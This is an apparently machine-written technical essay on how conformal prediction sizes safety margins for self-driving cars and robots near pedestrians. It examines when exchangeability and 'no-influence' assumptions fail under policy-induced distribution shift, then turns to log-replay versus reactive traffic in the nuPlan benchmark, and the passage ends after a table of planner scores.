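# When a controller changes how others behave: independence and exchangeability assumptions in learning-based safe control

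## How safety margins are calibrated on data, and when they stay valid

Learning-based safe control builds controllers on models trained from data and tries to guarantee their safety. A typical example is a self-driving car that has to pass pedestrians. Engineers can't write down equations for how a pedestrian moves, so they train a neural network on recorded walks to forecast where each person will be over the next few seconds. The forecast is sometimes wrong, and the network alone doesn't reliably indicate by how much. Engineers usually add a safety margin, so that the car avoids a region around the forecast position rather than only the position itself. In recent years, many researchers have set the size of this region with conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to construct a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability.

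Conformal prediction needs no model of the pedestrian and works with any predictor, including a bad one. It does need the past errors and the next error to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. A car that changes how people walk can break this property, though it does not always do so.

### From past errors to a margin

One car meets one pedestrian at a crossing. The car is the ego agent, the vehicle whose controller the engineer designs. Its state x_t at time step t consists of its position and speed, and its control input u_t consists of steering and acceleration. The next state follows from known dynamics, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). The policy π is the rule the car uses to choose u_t. The pedestrian's positions over the encounter form a random trajectory Y = (Y_0, …, Y_T) with an unknown distribution D. A predictor, trained beforehand on other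 recordings, supplies a forecast Ŷ = (Ŷ_0, …, Ŷ_T).

To size the margin, the engineer sets aside N further recordings that played no part in the training. These are the calibration data. For each of them she computes a nonconformity score, a number that says how far the forecast was from what happened. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, whose running example is also a car and a pedestrian, use the largest miss over the whole encounter:

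S = max over t of ‖Ŷ_t − Y_t‖

A pedestrian who never strays more than 0.4 m from the forecast has a score of at most 0.4 m, no matter when the largest deviation occurs. The engineer sorts the N scores and takes the ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the margin q, where α is the failure probability she will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. This procedure is called split conformal prediction because it splits the data into a training part and a calibration part.

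With N = 19 and α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest score. If the two largest scores were 0.93 m and 1.10 m, the margin would be 0.93 m. With only eight recordings, the formula gives a rank of nine, but there is no ninth score, so the only valid margin is infinite. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) gives the general minimum for a finite margin as 1/α − 1 samples, which is nine for a tolerance of 10% and ninety-nine for 1%.

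The planner then uses the margin q as a constraint. If the car must stay at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian, the planner keeps the car at least 0.5 m + q from the forecast position at every time step. By the triangle inequality, the car is then at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian whenever the pedestrian is within q of the forecast. Coverage is the probability that the pedestrian stays within q of the forecast for the whole trajectory. If the planner can find a plan that meets the constraint, the probability of a safe passage is at least as large as the coverage. It can be larger because a pedestrian who walks two metres off the forecast, away from the road, counts as a coverage failure but is in no danger.

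### Why exchangeability is enough

Calibration guarantees that the next score is at most q with probability at least 1−α. If we sort the new score together with the nineteen old ones, and nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the others, the new score is equally likely to take each of the twenty places. It is at most q when it takes one of the lowest eighteen, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the predictor, but a poor predictor has larger scores and therefore a larger margin.

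Exchangeability is the formal version of "nothing distinguishes the new encounter". *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random variables as exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in every order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent draws. The textbook gives the example of a pair of binary variables in which (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8, while (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8. Swapping the variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. The variables are not independent, because if the first is 0, the chance that the second is 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The rank argument requires only that the twenty places be equally likely, so it covers this kind of dependence.

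The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new encounters, which matters when N is small. With nineteen independent recordings, roughly one calibration set in twelve yields a margin whose true coverage is below 80%, while sets with unusually large errors yield margins that cover more than 90%. More recordings narrow this spread and limit how far average coverage can exceed 90%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) reports from earlier work that average coverage stays below 1−α + 1/(N+1) when no two scores are equal. With nineteen recordings, it therefore lies between 90% and 95%.

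Exchangeability is assumed between whole recordings. Time steps within a recording depend heavily on each other, since a pedestrian who is 0.6 m off the forecast now will be about 0.6 m off it a tenth of a second later. This dependence is not a problem when each recording contributes a single score, because the argument only reorders recordings. It becomes a problem if the engineer cuts nineteen recordings of fifty steps into 950 samples and calibrates on those. Fifty steps from one hesitant walker resemble each other far more than they resemble the next walker's steps, so the 950 errors are much weaker evidence than 950 independent ones would be. Several pedestrians who dodge one another can also be treated as one sample, because their joint trajectory includes their reactions to each other.

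### Independent recordings, a reactive car and reactive pedestrians

Three claims about these methods are easy to run together, and only one of them concerns the effect of the car on other people.

Independence between the calibration trajectories depends on how the data were collected, not on how the car drives. The assumption fails if, for example, the same ten commuters appear in half of the recordings.

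Conformal prediction does not restrict how the ego agent reacts to others, so a car can watch a pedestrian, brake and replan as often as needed. At every time step, the controller in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) senses the pedestrians, updates the forecasts and solves the planning problem again. If the pedestrians ignore the car, its reactions do not change their trajectories, and so do not change the scores.

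That others react to the ego agent is a claim about the pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write the pedestrian's next position as

y_{t+1} = f_Y(y_t, x_t, u_t, ν_t)

where ν_t is a random term that stands for the person's intentions. The car's state x_t and input u_t appear among the arguments, so the pedestrian is a reactive agent. Strike them out and the result is the no-influence assumption, which Lindemann and colleagues state separately from their assumption of independent recordings. The separation is correct. Nineteen recordings can be perfectly independent of each other while every person in them steps aside for the car.

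### A fixed policy, and a policy that changes

Pedestrians who react to the car do not by themselves invalidate the margin. Let D(π) be the distribution of the pedestrian's trajectory when the ego agent follows policy π. Suppose the engineer sends the car through the crossing nineteen times under one policy, with a different pedestrian each time, and calibrates on the recordings. The car then goes through a twentieth time under the same policy. Even if each pedestrian reacts strongly, all twenty trajectories come from D(π), so the rank argument still holds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use this fact as a building block. They run a fixed policy repeatedly, treat the runs as independent draws from D(π), and obtain a margin that is valid for that policy.

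This holds only if the pedestrians keep the same habits from the first run to the twentieth. Local residents might change theirs once they have learned that the car always yields. "The same policy" must also mean the whole rule, including whatever margin the planner was using when the engineer made the recordings.

For a fixed policy, then, the no-influence assumption is stronger than necessary. In practice, it is useful for reusing data across controllers. If the car has no effect on people, D(π) is the same distribution for every π, so the engineer can calibrate on recordings made under another controller, or on street-camera footage with no ego agent, and then redesign the controller repeatedly without collecting new data.

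If people do react, changing the policy from π to π' also changes the trajectory distribution from D(π) to D(π'), which is called a policy-induced distribution shift. In an example from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, recordings of people who cross in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with an encounter in which the car accelerates. The calibration scores and the new score then come from different distributions, so the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking.

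The margin is an input to the policy, so changing the margin changes the policy even if the engineer leaves everything else alone. Suppose she starts with a cautious margin of 2 m, records a set of encounters, and finds from the scores that 0.9 m would have been enough for 90% coverage. When she puts 0.9 m into the planner, the car passes up to 1.1 m closer, and people who used to ignore it may hurry, hesitate or step back. The 0.9 m was calibrated on encounters with a car that kept a 2 m margin, so it may no longer give 90% coverage. If she records new encounters and recalibrates, she gets another margin and therefore another policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. One family of methods repeats the recalibration until the margin settles, though it might never settle.

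### How much coverage a shift can cost

The damage has a limit, and the limit depends on how far apart the two distributions are. The relevant measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the engineer calibrates under π and then drives under π', then

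coverage under D(π') ≥ 1 − α − TV(D(π), D(π')).

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove this inequality in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* for predictors whose use changes the data, such as a credit score that alters how applicants behave. The proof carries over to driving policies. Once the calibration data are fixed, so is the margin q, and "the trajectory stays within q of the forecast" is a single event. Its probability under D(π') is lower than its probability under D(π) by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. Averaged over calibration sets, the probability under D(π) is at least 1−α, so the probability under D(π') is at least 1−α minus that distance. In the driving case, the new policy depends on the margin and therefore on the calibration data, so the distance in the formula has to be an average, or a worst case, over the policies that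 calibration might produce.

The bound can be exact. Suppose that under the old policy the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 m. The margin for α = 0.1 is then 0.9 m (with nineteen recordings, this is the average value of the 18th smallest score). When the engineer installs this margin, the car drives closer, and the pedestrians' reaction adds 0.3 m to every score. The new scores are uniform between 0.3 m and 1.3 m. Those between 0.3 m and 0.9 m stay within the margin, so coverage is 60%, and the margin fails in four encounters out of ten instead of the intended one. The old and new distributions overlap between 0.3 m and 1 m, which contains 70% of the mass of each, so their total variation distance is 0.3. The bound is therefore 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which equals the true coverage.

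Barber and colleagues have a more general bound that makes no assumption about how the samples depend on each other. It is looser, and guarantees only about 42% for the nineteen recordings of this example. The simpler inequality does better because it uses the fact that all the calibration data come from one distribution. Barber and colleagues also observe, more usefully here, that the bound holds with the distance between the error distributions, which can be much smaller than the distance between the raw data distributions. Suppose that under the new policy every pedestrian pauses to look at the car, which nobody did in the old recordings. The trajectory distributions then do not overlap, so their distance is 1 and a bound based on trajectories guarantees nothing. If the pause shifts the errors by only a few centimetres, a bound based on errors is still informative. Paul and Kuchibhotla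 use a distance that compares the two distributions only on intervals. It is never larger than total variation, and in the 0.3 m example the two are equal.

An engineer cannot use the bound directly, because she would need to know the distance before she drives under π', and the recordings that would reveal it do not exist yet. Even with samples from both distributions, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that estimating total variation is impractical without access to the two densities. More calibration data do not help either. Nineteen thousand recordings under the old policy would fix the margin at 0.9 m with great precision and leave coverage under the new policy at 60%. Paul and Kuchibhotla themselves call the practical utility of such corrected guarantees in conformal prediction debatable, for the related reason that the distance does not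 shrink as the sample grows. The inequality is better understood as a requirement on methods for reactive agents, which must supply some independent reason to believe that a change of policy changes the errors only a little.

Calibration does not show when that reason is missing. Mahrous and Di Pietro tested this kind of failure using real credit data and simulated applicants who adapt to the lending model. As they made the adaptation stronger, the coverage of intervals calibrated on earlier records fell well below its 90% target, while the intervals' width hardly changed. The experiment is about loans and its feedback is artificial, so the size of the loss can't be used to estimate the loss in traffic. But the mechanism is the same as at the crossing, because data recorded before people react to a system doesn't include their reaction.

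A reaction can also make people easier to predict. Suppose the cautious car with the 2 m margin crept towards the crossing, and pedestrians hesitated, unsure whether it would stop. The car with the 0.9 m margin drives through at a steady speed, and they wait at the kerb. The scores are now uniform between 0 and 0.5 m, so the 0.9 m margin covers every encounter, although 0.45 m would have been enough for the desired 90%. The total variation distance is 0.5, larger than in the harmful case, and the bound guarantees only 40% coverage when the true figure is 100%. The distance measures how much the distribution of errors changes, but not whether the errors grow or shrink. Barber and colleagues likewise point out that, for shifts in general, coverage is too low if outcomes become more variable and too high if they become less variable, and that without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance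 which will happen.

Too much coverage can stop a vehicle that could safely proceed. On a narrow street, a planner that keeps twice the necessary margin may find no admissible path past a person who is standing still.

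## A self-driving car among pedestrians who are assumed not to react

Several later papers take the no-influence assumption from Lindemann and colleagues, who posted their paper in 2022 and published it in 2023. They wanted a planner whose safety guarantee holds whatever trajectory predictor it uses and however the pedestrians walk, which to their knowledge nobody had achieved before.

N pedestrians share the scene with the car, and Y_t now stands for all their positions at time t together. The guarantee rests on two assumptions:

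- Assumption 1: whatever inputs (u_0, …, u_{t−1}) the car applies, and whatever states (x_0, …, x_t) result, the pedestrians' trajectory (Y_0, Y_1, …) keeps the distribution D.
- Assumption 2: the engineer has K recorded trajectories Y^(1), …, Y^(K), each an independent draw from D.

The recordings are relevant to the drive because both assumptions refer to the same D. Under Assumption 2, the recorded pedestrians are a sample from D, and under Assumption 1, the pedestrians the car is about to meet are one more draw from it, however the car drives. In the notation of the previous section, D(π) = D for every policy π.

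Safety means that a constraint function c stays at or above zero. For collision avoidance, Lindemann and colleagues give the example c(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ − 0.5, which is negative when the car is within half a metre of a pedestrian. The controller has to achieve

P(c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ 0 for all t = 1, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ,

where T is the number of time steps in the drive and δ is the acceptable failure probability, called α in the previous section.

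### A margin for every time step

In the crossing example, each recording had a single score, its largest miss. Lindemann and colleagues instead calibrate many margins, where C_{τ|t} is the margin for forecasts made at time t about a later time τ. To find it, they run the predictor on each calibration recording up to time t, measure how far each forecast for time τ was from the true position, and apply the usual quantile rule to these distances.

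Each margin can fail, and a drive of T steps relies on T of them. The method therefore allows each one a failure probability of only δ/T. By the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, here T × δ/T = δ. The bound holds however the events depend on each other, so the strong dependence between neighbouring time steps does not invalidate it. The result is two statements, one about forecasts made at the start of the drive and one about forecasts made a single step ahead:

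P(‖Y_τ − Ŷ_{τ|0}‖ ≤ C_{τ|0} for all τ = 1, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ

P(‖Y_{t+1} − Ŷ_{t+1|t}‖ ≤ C_{t+1|t} for all t = 0, …, T−1) ≥ 1 − δ

Dividing δ by T requires more calibration data. With δ = 0.1 and T = 20, each margin may fail with probability 0.005, so a finite margin needs at least 1/0.005 − 1 = 199 calibration trajectories. With 199, the rank is 200 × 0.995 = 199, so the margin is the largest error in the set. The single score in the previous section needs only nine recordings for the same δ.

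The union bound also tends to give margins that are larger than necessary. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann et al., 2024), a survey, shows this in an example with simulated pedestrians, T = 20, δ = 0.05 and 596 calibration trajectories, averaged over 500 repetitions. The per-step margins covered the whole trajectory in 99.4% of cases, against a target of 95%. Using a single score per trajectory gave 94.6% coverage with smaller regions. For that score, the survey divides the error at each time step by a typical error for that step, estimated from 50 extra trajectories. Without this division, the errors at distant time steps, which are the largest, would determine the margin for all the others.

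### From margins to a guarantee about the drive

The controller is a form of model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a plan over a short horizon and carries out its first step. At time t, it looks for inputs that minimise a cost, for example the car's speed or its distance from the goal, while respecting the car's dynamics and physical limits. It also has to satisfy

c(x_τ, Ŷ_{τ|t}) ≥ L · C_{τ|t} for τ = t+1, …, t+H,

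where H is the number of steps that the plan looks ahead. L is the Lipschitz constant of c, which means that c changes by at most L metres when a pedestrian's position changes by one metre. For the collision constraint above, L is 1, and the condition is the 0.5 m + q rule from the crossing, with a separate margin for each time step.

Lindemann and colleagues prove two theorems about this controller. The first covers open-loop control, in which the car plans the whole drive at time 0 and carries out the plan without using new observations. If the optimisation problem has a solution with H = T, the drive is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The second gives the same guarantee for closed-loop control, in which the car replans at every step, provided the problem has a solution each time.

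The open-loop plan depends on forecasts up to T steps ahead, which are poor and have large margins. The closed-loop guarantee needs only the one-step margins C_{t+1|t}, because the car replans before it reaches later times. Margins for those later times still affect the plan, but *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* points out that a planner can use the smaller one-step margins throughout its horizon without losing the guarantee.

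Both theorems assume that the planner finds a solution. If the pedestrians' regions block every path, the theorems do not apply, and the car needs some other rule. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* calls a full solution an open problem, because the constraints depend on forecasts that nobody knows in advance.

### The line of the proof that needs the assumption

The proof of the closed-loop theorem is short. Because the planner found a solution at time t, c(x_{t+1}, Ŷ_{t+1|t}) is at least L · C_{t+1|t}. By the definition of L, moving the pedestrian from the forecast position to the true one lowers c by at most L times the forecast error. Together,

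c(x_{t+1}, Y_{t+1}) ≥ L · (C_{t+1|t} − ‖Y_{t+1} − Ŷ_{t+1|t}‖).

The right-hand side is non-negative whenever the forecast error is within the margin. The argument so far is purely geometric, so it holds for any pedestrian, including one who jumps out of the car's way.

In the last line of the proof, Lindemann and colleagues conclude from the one-step coverage statement that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the errors are within their margins. They need Assumption 1 here because they proved the coverage statement for a trajectory drawn from D, the distribution of the recordings. The Y in the last line is the trajectory that people walk while this car, with these margins, drives among them. If people react, Y comes from D(π), and nothing in the proof connects D(π) with the recordings. The open-loop proof uses the assumption at the same point.

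The assumption can therefore fail without much harm, as long as the one-step errors stay about as large as before. If the forecast is updated each time the car replans, it can account for a pedestrian's new direction as soon as the pedestrian has turned, so the danger is during the turn itself. In open-loop control, a turn in the second step makes every later forecast inaccurate, because the car never observes the pedestrian again.

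### The experiments

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings, both with δ = 0.05. Their predictor was a social LSTM, a recurrent neural network that forecasts several pedestrians jointly and so accounts for how they affect each other.

The first setting was a mobile robot among three pedestrians. ORCA, a crowd simulator in which pedestrians avoid one another, generated 4,500 trajectories, with 2,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The robot planned eight times per second over T = 20 steps. With these numbers, each margin is the fifth largest of 2,000 errors. The pedestrians stayed within the open-loop regions for the whole drive in 498 of the 500 test trajectories (99.6%), which is well above the required 95% and agrees with the excess that the survey found. Replanning also made the robot more efficient. The objective it minimised, which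 penalises speed and so indirectly distance, averaged 367.1 in closed loop and 414 in open loop.

The second setting was an intersection in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four pedestrians who walked at random speeds between random start and goal points. The researchers collected 2,600 trajectories and used 1,000 for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the car planned five seconds ahead, twice per second. The open-loop problem had no solution over such a long drive. In closed loop, the car violated the safety constraint in one of the 100 runs. If the true violation rate were 5%, the chance of seeing one violation or none would be about 4%. The one-step regions contained the pedestrians 99.985% of the time, above the guaranteed 99.83%.

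The paper presents the single violation in 100 runs as confirmation of the closed-loop theorem, but the controller used in CARLA differs slightly from the one in the theorem. A 30-second run at two steps per second has 60 steps, but δ was divided by 30 because calibration trajectories were slow to collect. The union bound over 60 steps therefore guarantees 90%, not 95%. With division by 60, each margin would have been the largest of the 1,500 errors. Margins for the same look-ahead time were also similar throughout the drive, so the controller used the smallest of them at every step. And since CARLA's car did not move exactly like the car in the equations, the planner was allowed to violate the constraint slightly when it would otherwise have found no solution. These are sensible engineering choices, but they mean that the result shows how well the method works in practice, with no proof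 behind the exact number.

The simulated pedestrians almost certainly could not react to the vehicle in either setting. The paper doesn't state this directly, but it describes running the controller on test trajectories from the collected data, which were fixed before the controller chose its first input. The ORCA pedestrians reacted only to each other, in a scene with three pedestrians and no robot. Assumption 1 was therefore true by construction, and the experiments could not show what happens when it is false.

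### Does careful driving leave pedestrians unchanged?

Lindemann and colleagues know that the assumption is an idealisation. They say that it holds approximately in many applications, and their example is a self-driving car that takes conservative actions and moves in a socially acceptable way, so that pedestrians behave as they would have anyway. In a later remark they concede that they ignore cases such as a robot that comes too close to a person. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* makes the argument more precise. It splits a pedestrian's next position into two terms:

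y_{t+1} = h(y_t, ν_t) + g(y_t, x_t)

The term h is where the person would have gone without the vehicle, given the random term ν_t, and g is the vehicle's effect, such as pushing the person away. The survey argues that g is usually small when the safety margin is conservative, and that the guarantee is unlikely to degrade dramatically.

How small the car's effect on the pedestrian has to be depends on the size of the ordinary forecast errors. Suppose a pedestrian's progress along his path varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 10 cm, independently and with a normal distribution, and the predictor uses his correct average speed. With plenty of calibration data, δ = 0.1 and T = 20, the one-step margin is about 28 cm, and at least one miss occurs in 9.5% of encounters. If the car makes him hurry so that he gets 2 cm further in every step, and the predictor still uses his old average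 speed, misses occur in about 11% of encounters, which supports the survey's expectation. If he gets 10 cm further in every step, they occur in about 51%. This sensitivity is partly due to the union bound, which limits the failure probability of each step to 0.5%. A shift of one standard deviation raises that probability to 3.5% in each of the 20 steps.

Adding only 10 cm to the margin would have covered the second case, but choosing that amount requires knowing the size of the push, and test pedestrians who cannot react provide no information about it. The survey mentions a coverage bound of the form 1 − δ − δ̃, where δ̃ grows with the distance between the two trajectory distributions, but such bounds can be very loose. In the 2 cm case, the total variation distance between the trajectories is already about 0.35, and the inequality from the previous section guarantees only 55% coverage,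 while actual coverage is 89%.

The defence is also in tension with the purpose of the method. It needs the car to be cautious, but the car's caution depends on a margin set by the predictor's past errors, which engineers work to reduce. A better predictor gives a smaller margin, so the car passes closer to people, which is when, as the paper notes, the assumption is least likely to hold. The closed-loop controller is attractive because it is less conservative than the open-loop one and takes a more direct path to the goal.

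Experiments in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) give an idea of the size of this effect on driving. A robot moved among 40 moving obstacles, once with an accurate predictor and once with a less accurate one that needed less computation but had larger errors and therefore larger margins. With the most computing time available, the robot needed on average 169.9 steps to reach its goal with the accurate predictor and 194.9 with the less accurate one, about 15% more. The averages include only successful runs, and the two predictors also make different forecasts, so the margins may not explain the whole difference. But Yang, Lee and Han also prove that, with the forecasts held fixed, larger margins can never make the earliest possible arrival earlier. A pedestrian watching the two robots would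 see one take a more direct route than the other, although both use the same controller.

Pedestrians can respond to caution too. If a car always stops early, they may learn to step out in front of it. Whether conservative driving supports the assumption depends on the recordings. If they come from a street camera and contain no cars, even the most considerate car changes what pedestrians see. If they contain ordinary traffic, the recorded people were dealing with human drivers, so a much more careful driver is also a change. The assumption is best supported when the car drives as the vehicles in the recordings did.

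The defence is even weaker when the other agents also plan. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), every agent predicts the others and avoids them, and the ego agent uses the calibrated margin as its collision threshold. When the threshold changes, the ego agent takes different paths, and the others plan around those paths. This is the "chicken-and-egg" problem from the previous section. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calls it a "logical deadlock".

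### Why the assumption is so common

The most practical reason for this assumption is that the data exist. Researchers have filmed pedestrians from above for years, and the best-known collections, ETH and UCY, show people in public places with no robot among them. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots in crowds, still trains its predictor on them, although it adjusts its margins during the drive. Lindemann and colleagues call their data assumption unrestrictive because pedestrian data are available in autonomous driving. Recordings of how people respond to a new controller exist only after someone has built it and driven it among people, but a safety guarantee is supposed to come before that drive.

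A second advantage, described in the previous section, is that a single calibration works for every later version of the controller. If people react, changing the cost function, the speed limit or the vehicle may require new recordings, and with per-step margins each new set must contain hundreds of trajectories.

The assumption also keeps the optimisation manageable. When the solver starts at time t, the forecast Ŷ_{τ|t} and the margin C_{τ|t} are fixed numbers. The problem can then be convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall, and solvers find it quickly. For example, a rule that keeps the car at least half a metre short of the pedestrian, measured along the road, is a linear constraint on the car's position. With linear dynamics and a convex cost, the problem is convex. If the forecast depended on the car's plan, the constraint would contain a neural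 network evaluated on the inputs that the solver is still choosing, and the problem would generally not be convex.

But the benefit is smaller than Lindemann and colleagues suggest. They list convexity of c in the car's position among the conditions for a convex problem, but a constraint of the form c ≥ LC gives a convex set when c is concave. The distance to a pedestrian is convex, and the area outside a circle around the pedestrian is not a convex set, because a straight line between two points in that area can pass through the circle. They used a general nonlinear solver in their own experiments.

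Finally, the alternative offered little guarantee of safety. Lindemann and colleagues divide earlier planners into non-interactive ones, which first forecast the pedestrians' movements and then plan around the forecast, and interactive ones, which choose a path and forecast people's response to it at the same time. They write that the response is hard to model and that existing interactive methods failed to provide quantifiable safety guarantees. In 2022, the choice was therefore between an exact guarantee under a doubtful assumption and a more realistic model with no guarantee. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the interactive planners, because the non-interactive planner has no proven guarantee either on a street where people do react.

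### The assumption in later papers

Papers that build on this work usually restate the assumption openly. In *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) extend the method to tasks with timing requirements, such as reaching one area within ten steps and then staying out of another. They call the assumption that D does not depend on the car's states x a restriction, and defend it with the same example of conservative driving. They write that such driving alters pedestrians' behaviour "minimally", which is more careful than the original paper's claim that the behaviour does not change. They add that robust or adaptive versions of conformal prediction could relax the restriction.

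Yang and colleagues name their version "Obstacles Non-interacting with Agent" and describe it as commonly used in robot planning, with Lindemann and colleagues as the example. Its purpose, they write, is to prevent distribution shift and keep the conformal coverage. They state first that D does not depend on the robot's inputs or trajectory, and then give a formula for this:

(Y_{t+1}, Y_{t+2}, …) ⫫ (x_0, …, x_t) | (Y_0, …, Y_t)

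The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of". Once the obstacle's past is known, the robot's past adds no information about the obstacle's future.

The formula is weaker than the sentence it is meant to express. Suppose the robot starts from a known position and its controller is deterministic, so that what it has seen of the obstacles determines all its movements. Then the obstacles' past determines the robot's past, which adds no information, so the formula is true even if every obstacle swerves whenever the robot comes near. The coverage proof requires that the obstacles' future, given their past, have the same distribution whichever policy the robot follows. This requirement compares policies, so no amount of data from a single deterministic policy can test it. Yang and colleagues mention interaction-aware predictors as future work.

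*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to drop the assumption. It starts from the observation that the people a car meets rarely behave like those in its data, for example because traffic density, road visibility or social norms differ. The aim is a guarantee that still holds despite these differences in behavior.

The method assumes that an observable quantity η, called a nuisance parameter, indicates what kind of environment the car is in. A diffusion model, which is a generative neural network, is trained in advance to produce synthetic forecast errors for any given η. During the drive, the car estimates η from a short period of observation, generates a set of errors for that value, and calibrates its margin on them. Since the synthetic errors differ somewhat from real ones, the planner enlarges the margin by a correction that depends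 on r, an upper bound on the distance between the two error distributions. If r is a true bound, coverage is at least 1 − δ in the new environment.

In the ORCA experiment, the ego agent has to get past two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. For the ten test environments, Rahaman and colleagues made the obstacles slightly faster than in the original data and moved their goals further sideways in each successive environment. They trained the diffusion model on five of the environments and held out the other five. Here η was the obstacles' average sideways speed. The target was 90%.

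The open-loop controller often violated the safety constraint when it used the original method of Lindemann and colleagues with its fixed calibration data. Replanning reduced collisions, even where coverage had deteriorated. The margins with the correction kept coverage at the target and safety nearly perfect in all ten environments. Without the correction, synthetic errors were not enough to prevent violations in open loop. Generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors and solving the planning problem took less than half a second per step, compared with 42 milliseconds for planning alone.

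These results concern shifts with outside causes. In Rahaman and colleagues' formulas, the distribution during the drive depends on a hidden property of the environment and not on the ego agent's policy, so the model lets fog or a busy street, but not the car's behaviour, change how people walk. They do mention "couplings between agents" as a possible cause of shift, which could suggest that reactions are included, but in their conclusion they leave shifts caused by responses to the ego agent's behaviour to future work.

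It would be hard to treat the policy as one more nuisance parameter and have the diffusion model generate errors for "pedestrians near a car that drives like this". The model would need recordings of people's reactions to a range of policies, and the street-camera data that made it convenient to assume no reaction contain none. The car can measure traffic density before it chooses its margin, but it can't measure the policy then, because the policy isn't determined until the margin is fixed. An indirect measurement could also mislead the car. If obstacles swerve because of the ego agent, their sideways speed rises, and the method calibrates as if they had been heading for different goals from the start.

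## Driving planners tested against recorded traffic

Lindemann and colleagues ran their controller among pedestrians whose trajectories were fixed before the run began. Developers of self-driving software test their planners in much the same way, on a far larger scale. They replace the car that recorded a traffic scene with a simulated one, which the planner drives while the other road users repeat their recorded paths. This method, called log replay, assumes that the planner's driving does not influence the other road users.

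### Two errors from one braking manoeuvre

Suppose a recorded car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with another car 20 m behind it at the same speed. The planner under test, driving in place of the first car, detects a pedestrian at the kerb and brakes at 3 m/s², although the recorded driver did not. The replayed car behind keeps its speed and hits the braking car after about 3.7 seconds. A real driver who started to brake equally hard one second later would have stopped 5 m behind it. The test therefore penalises a cautious planner for a collision that would not have happened on a real road.

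If the planner brakes for a shadow, a surprised driver behind might swerve into the next lane and hit a cyclist. The replayed car never swerves, so the test cannot show that the braking was dangerous. Some benchmarks, including the two discussed below, do not penalize the planner when another car hits it from behind. This rule protects both the cautious planner and the one that brakes for shadows.

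Both errors appear in *SimNet* (2021), an early traffic simulator learned from recordings. The paper evaluated one planner twice, first under log replay and then among simulated cars that react. Rear collisions fell from 60 to 2 because the cars behind now slowed down. Errors of passiveness, such as standing still when the car should drive, rose from 32 to 124. Some of these are probably former rear collisions in which the car behind now waits, but that explains at most 58 of the 92 additional errors. The rest did not show up under replay because the neighbouring cars always moved off as they had in the recording.

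### Recorded, rule-following and learned traffic in nuPlan

nuPlan is the most widely used benchmark for such tests. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built it from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. The score, from 0 to 100, combines progress, time to collision and comfort, and drops to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

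Users of nuPlan can choose between log replay and traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for the acceleration of a car behind another one:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^k − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the gap it should keep, a its maximum acceleration and k a constant. In the braking example, an IDM car slows down because s shrinks. But the formula accounts only for the vehicle ahead in the same lane. If the planner's car tries to move over from the next lane, an IDM car does not react until the planner's car is in its lane, and then often brakes too hard.

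Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, added a third kind of traffic. They trained SMART, a neural network that predicts how all vehicles in a scene will move next, on nuPlan recordings. Every half second, the simulator feeds it the last second of traffic, including what the planner's car has just done, and carries out the most probable next movements. They then rescored 14 planners. On Val14, a standard set of 1,090 scenarios, some of the results were:

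| Planner | Log replay | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| PLUTO (imitation of human drivers, plus rules) | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 94 | 80 | 76 |

The replay scores come from earlier publications, so small differences in that column mean little, but larger ones are informative. PLUTO matches PDM-Closed under replay but scores six points lower when the traffic reacts. The planners that imitate human drivers lose the most points, and the last row suggests why. The recorded path was a good drive among the original cars, but it scores 14 points lower among cars that behave differently because it cannot adapt to them.

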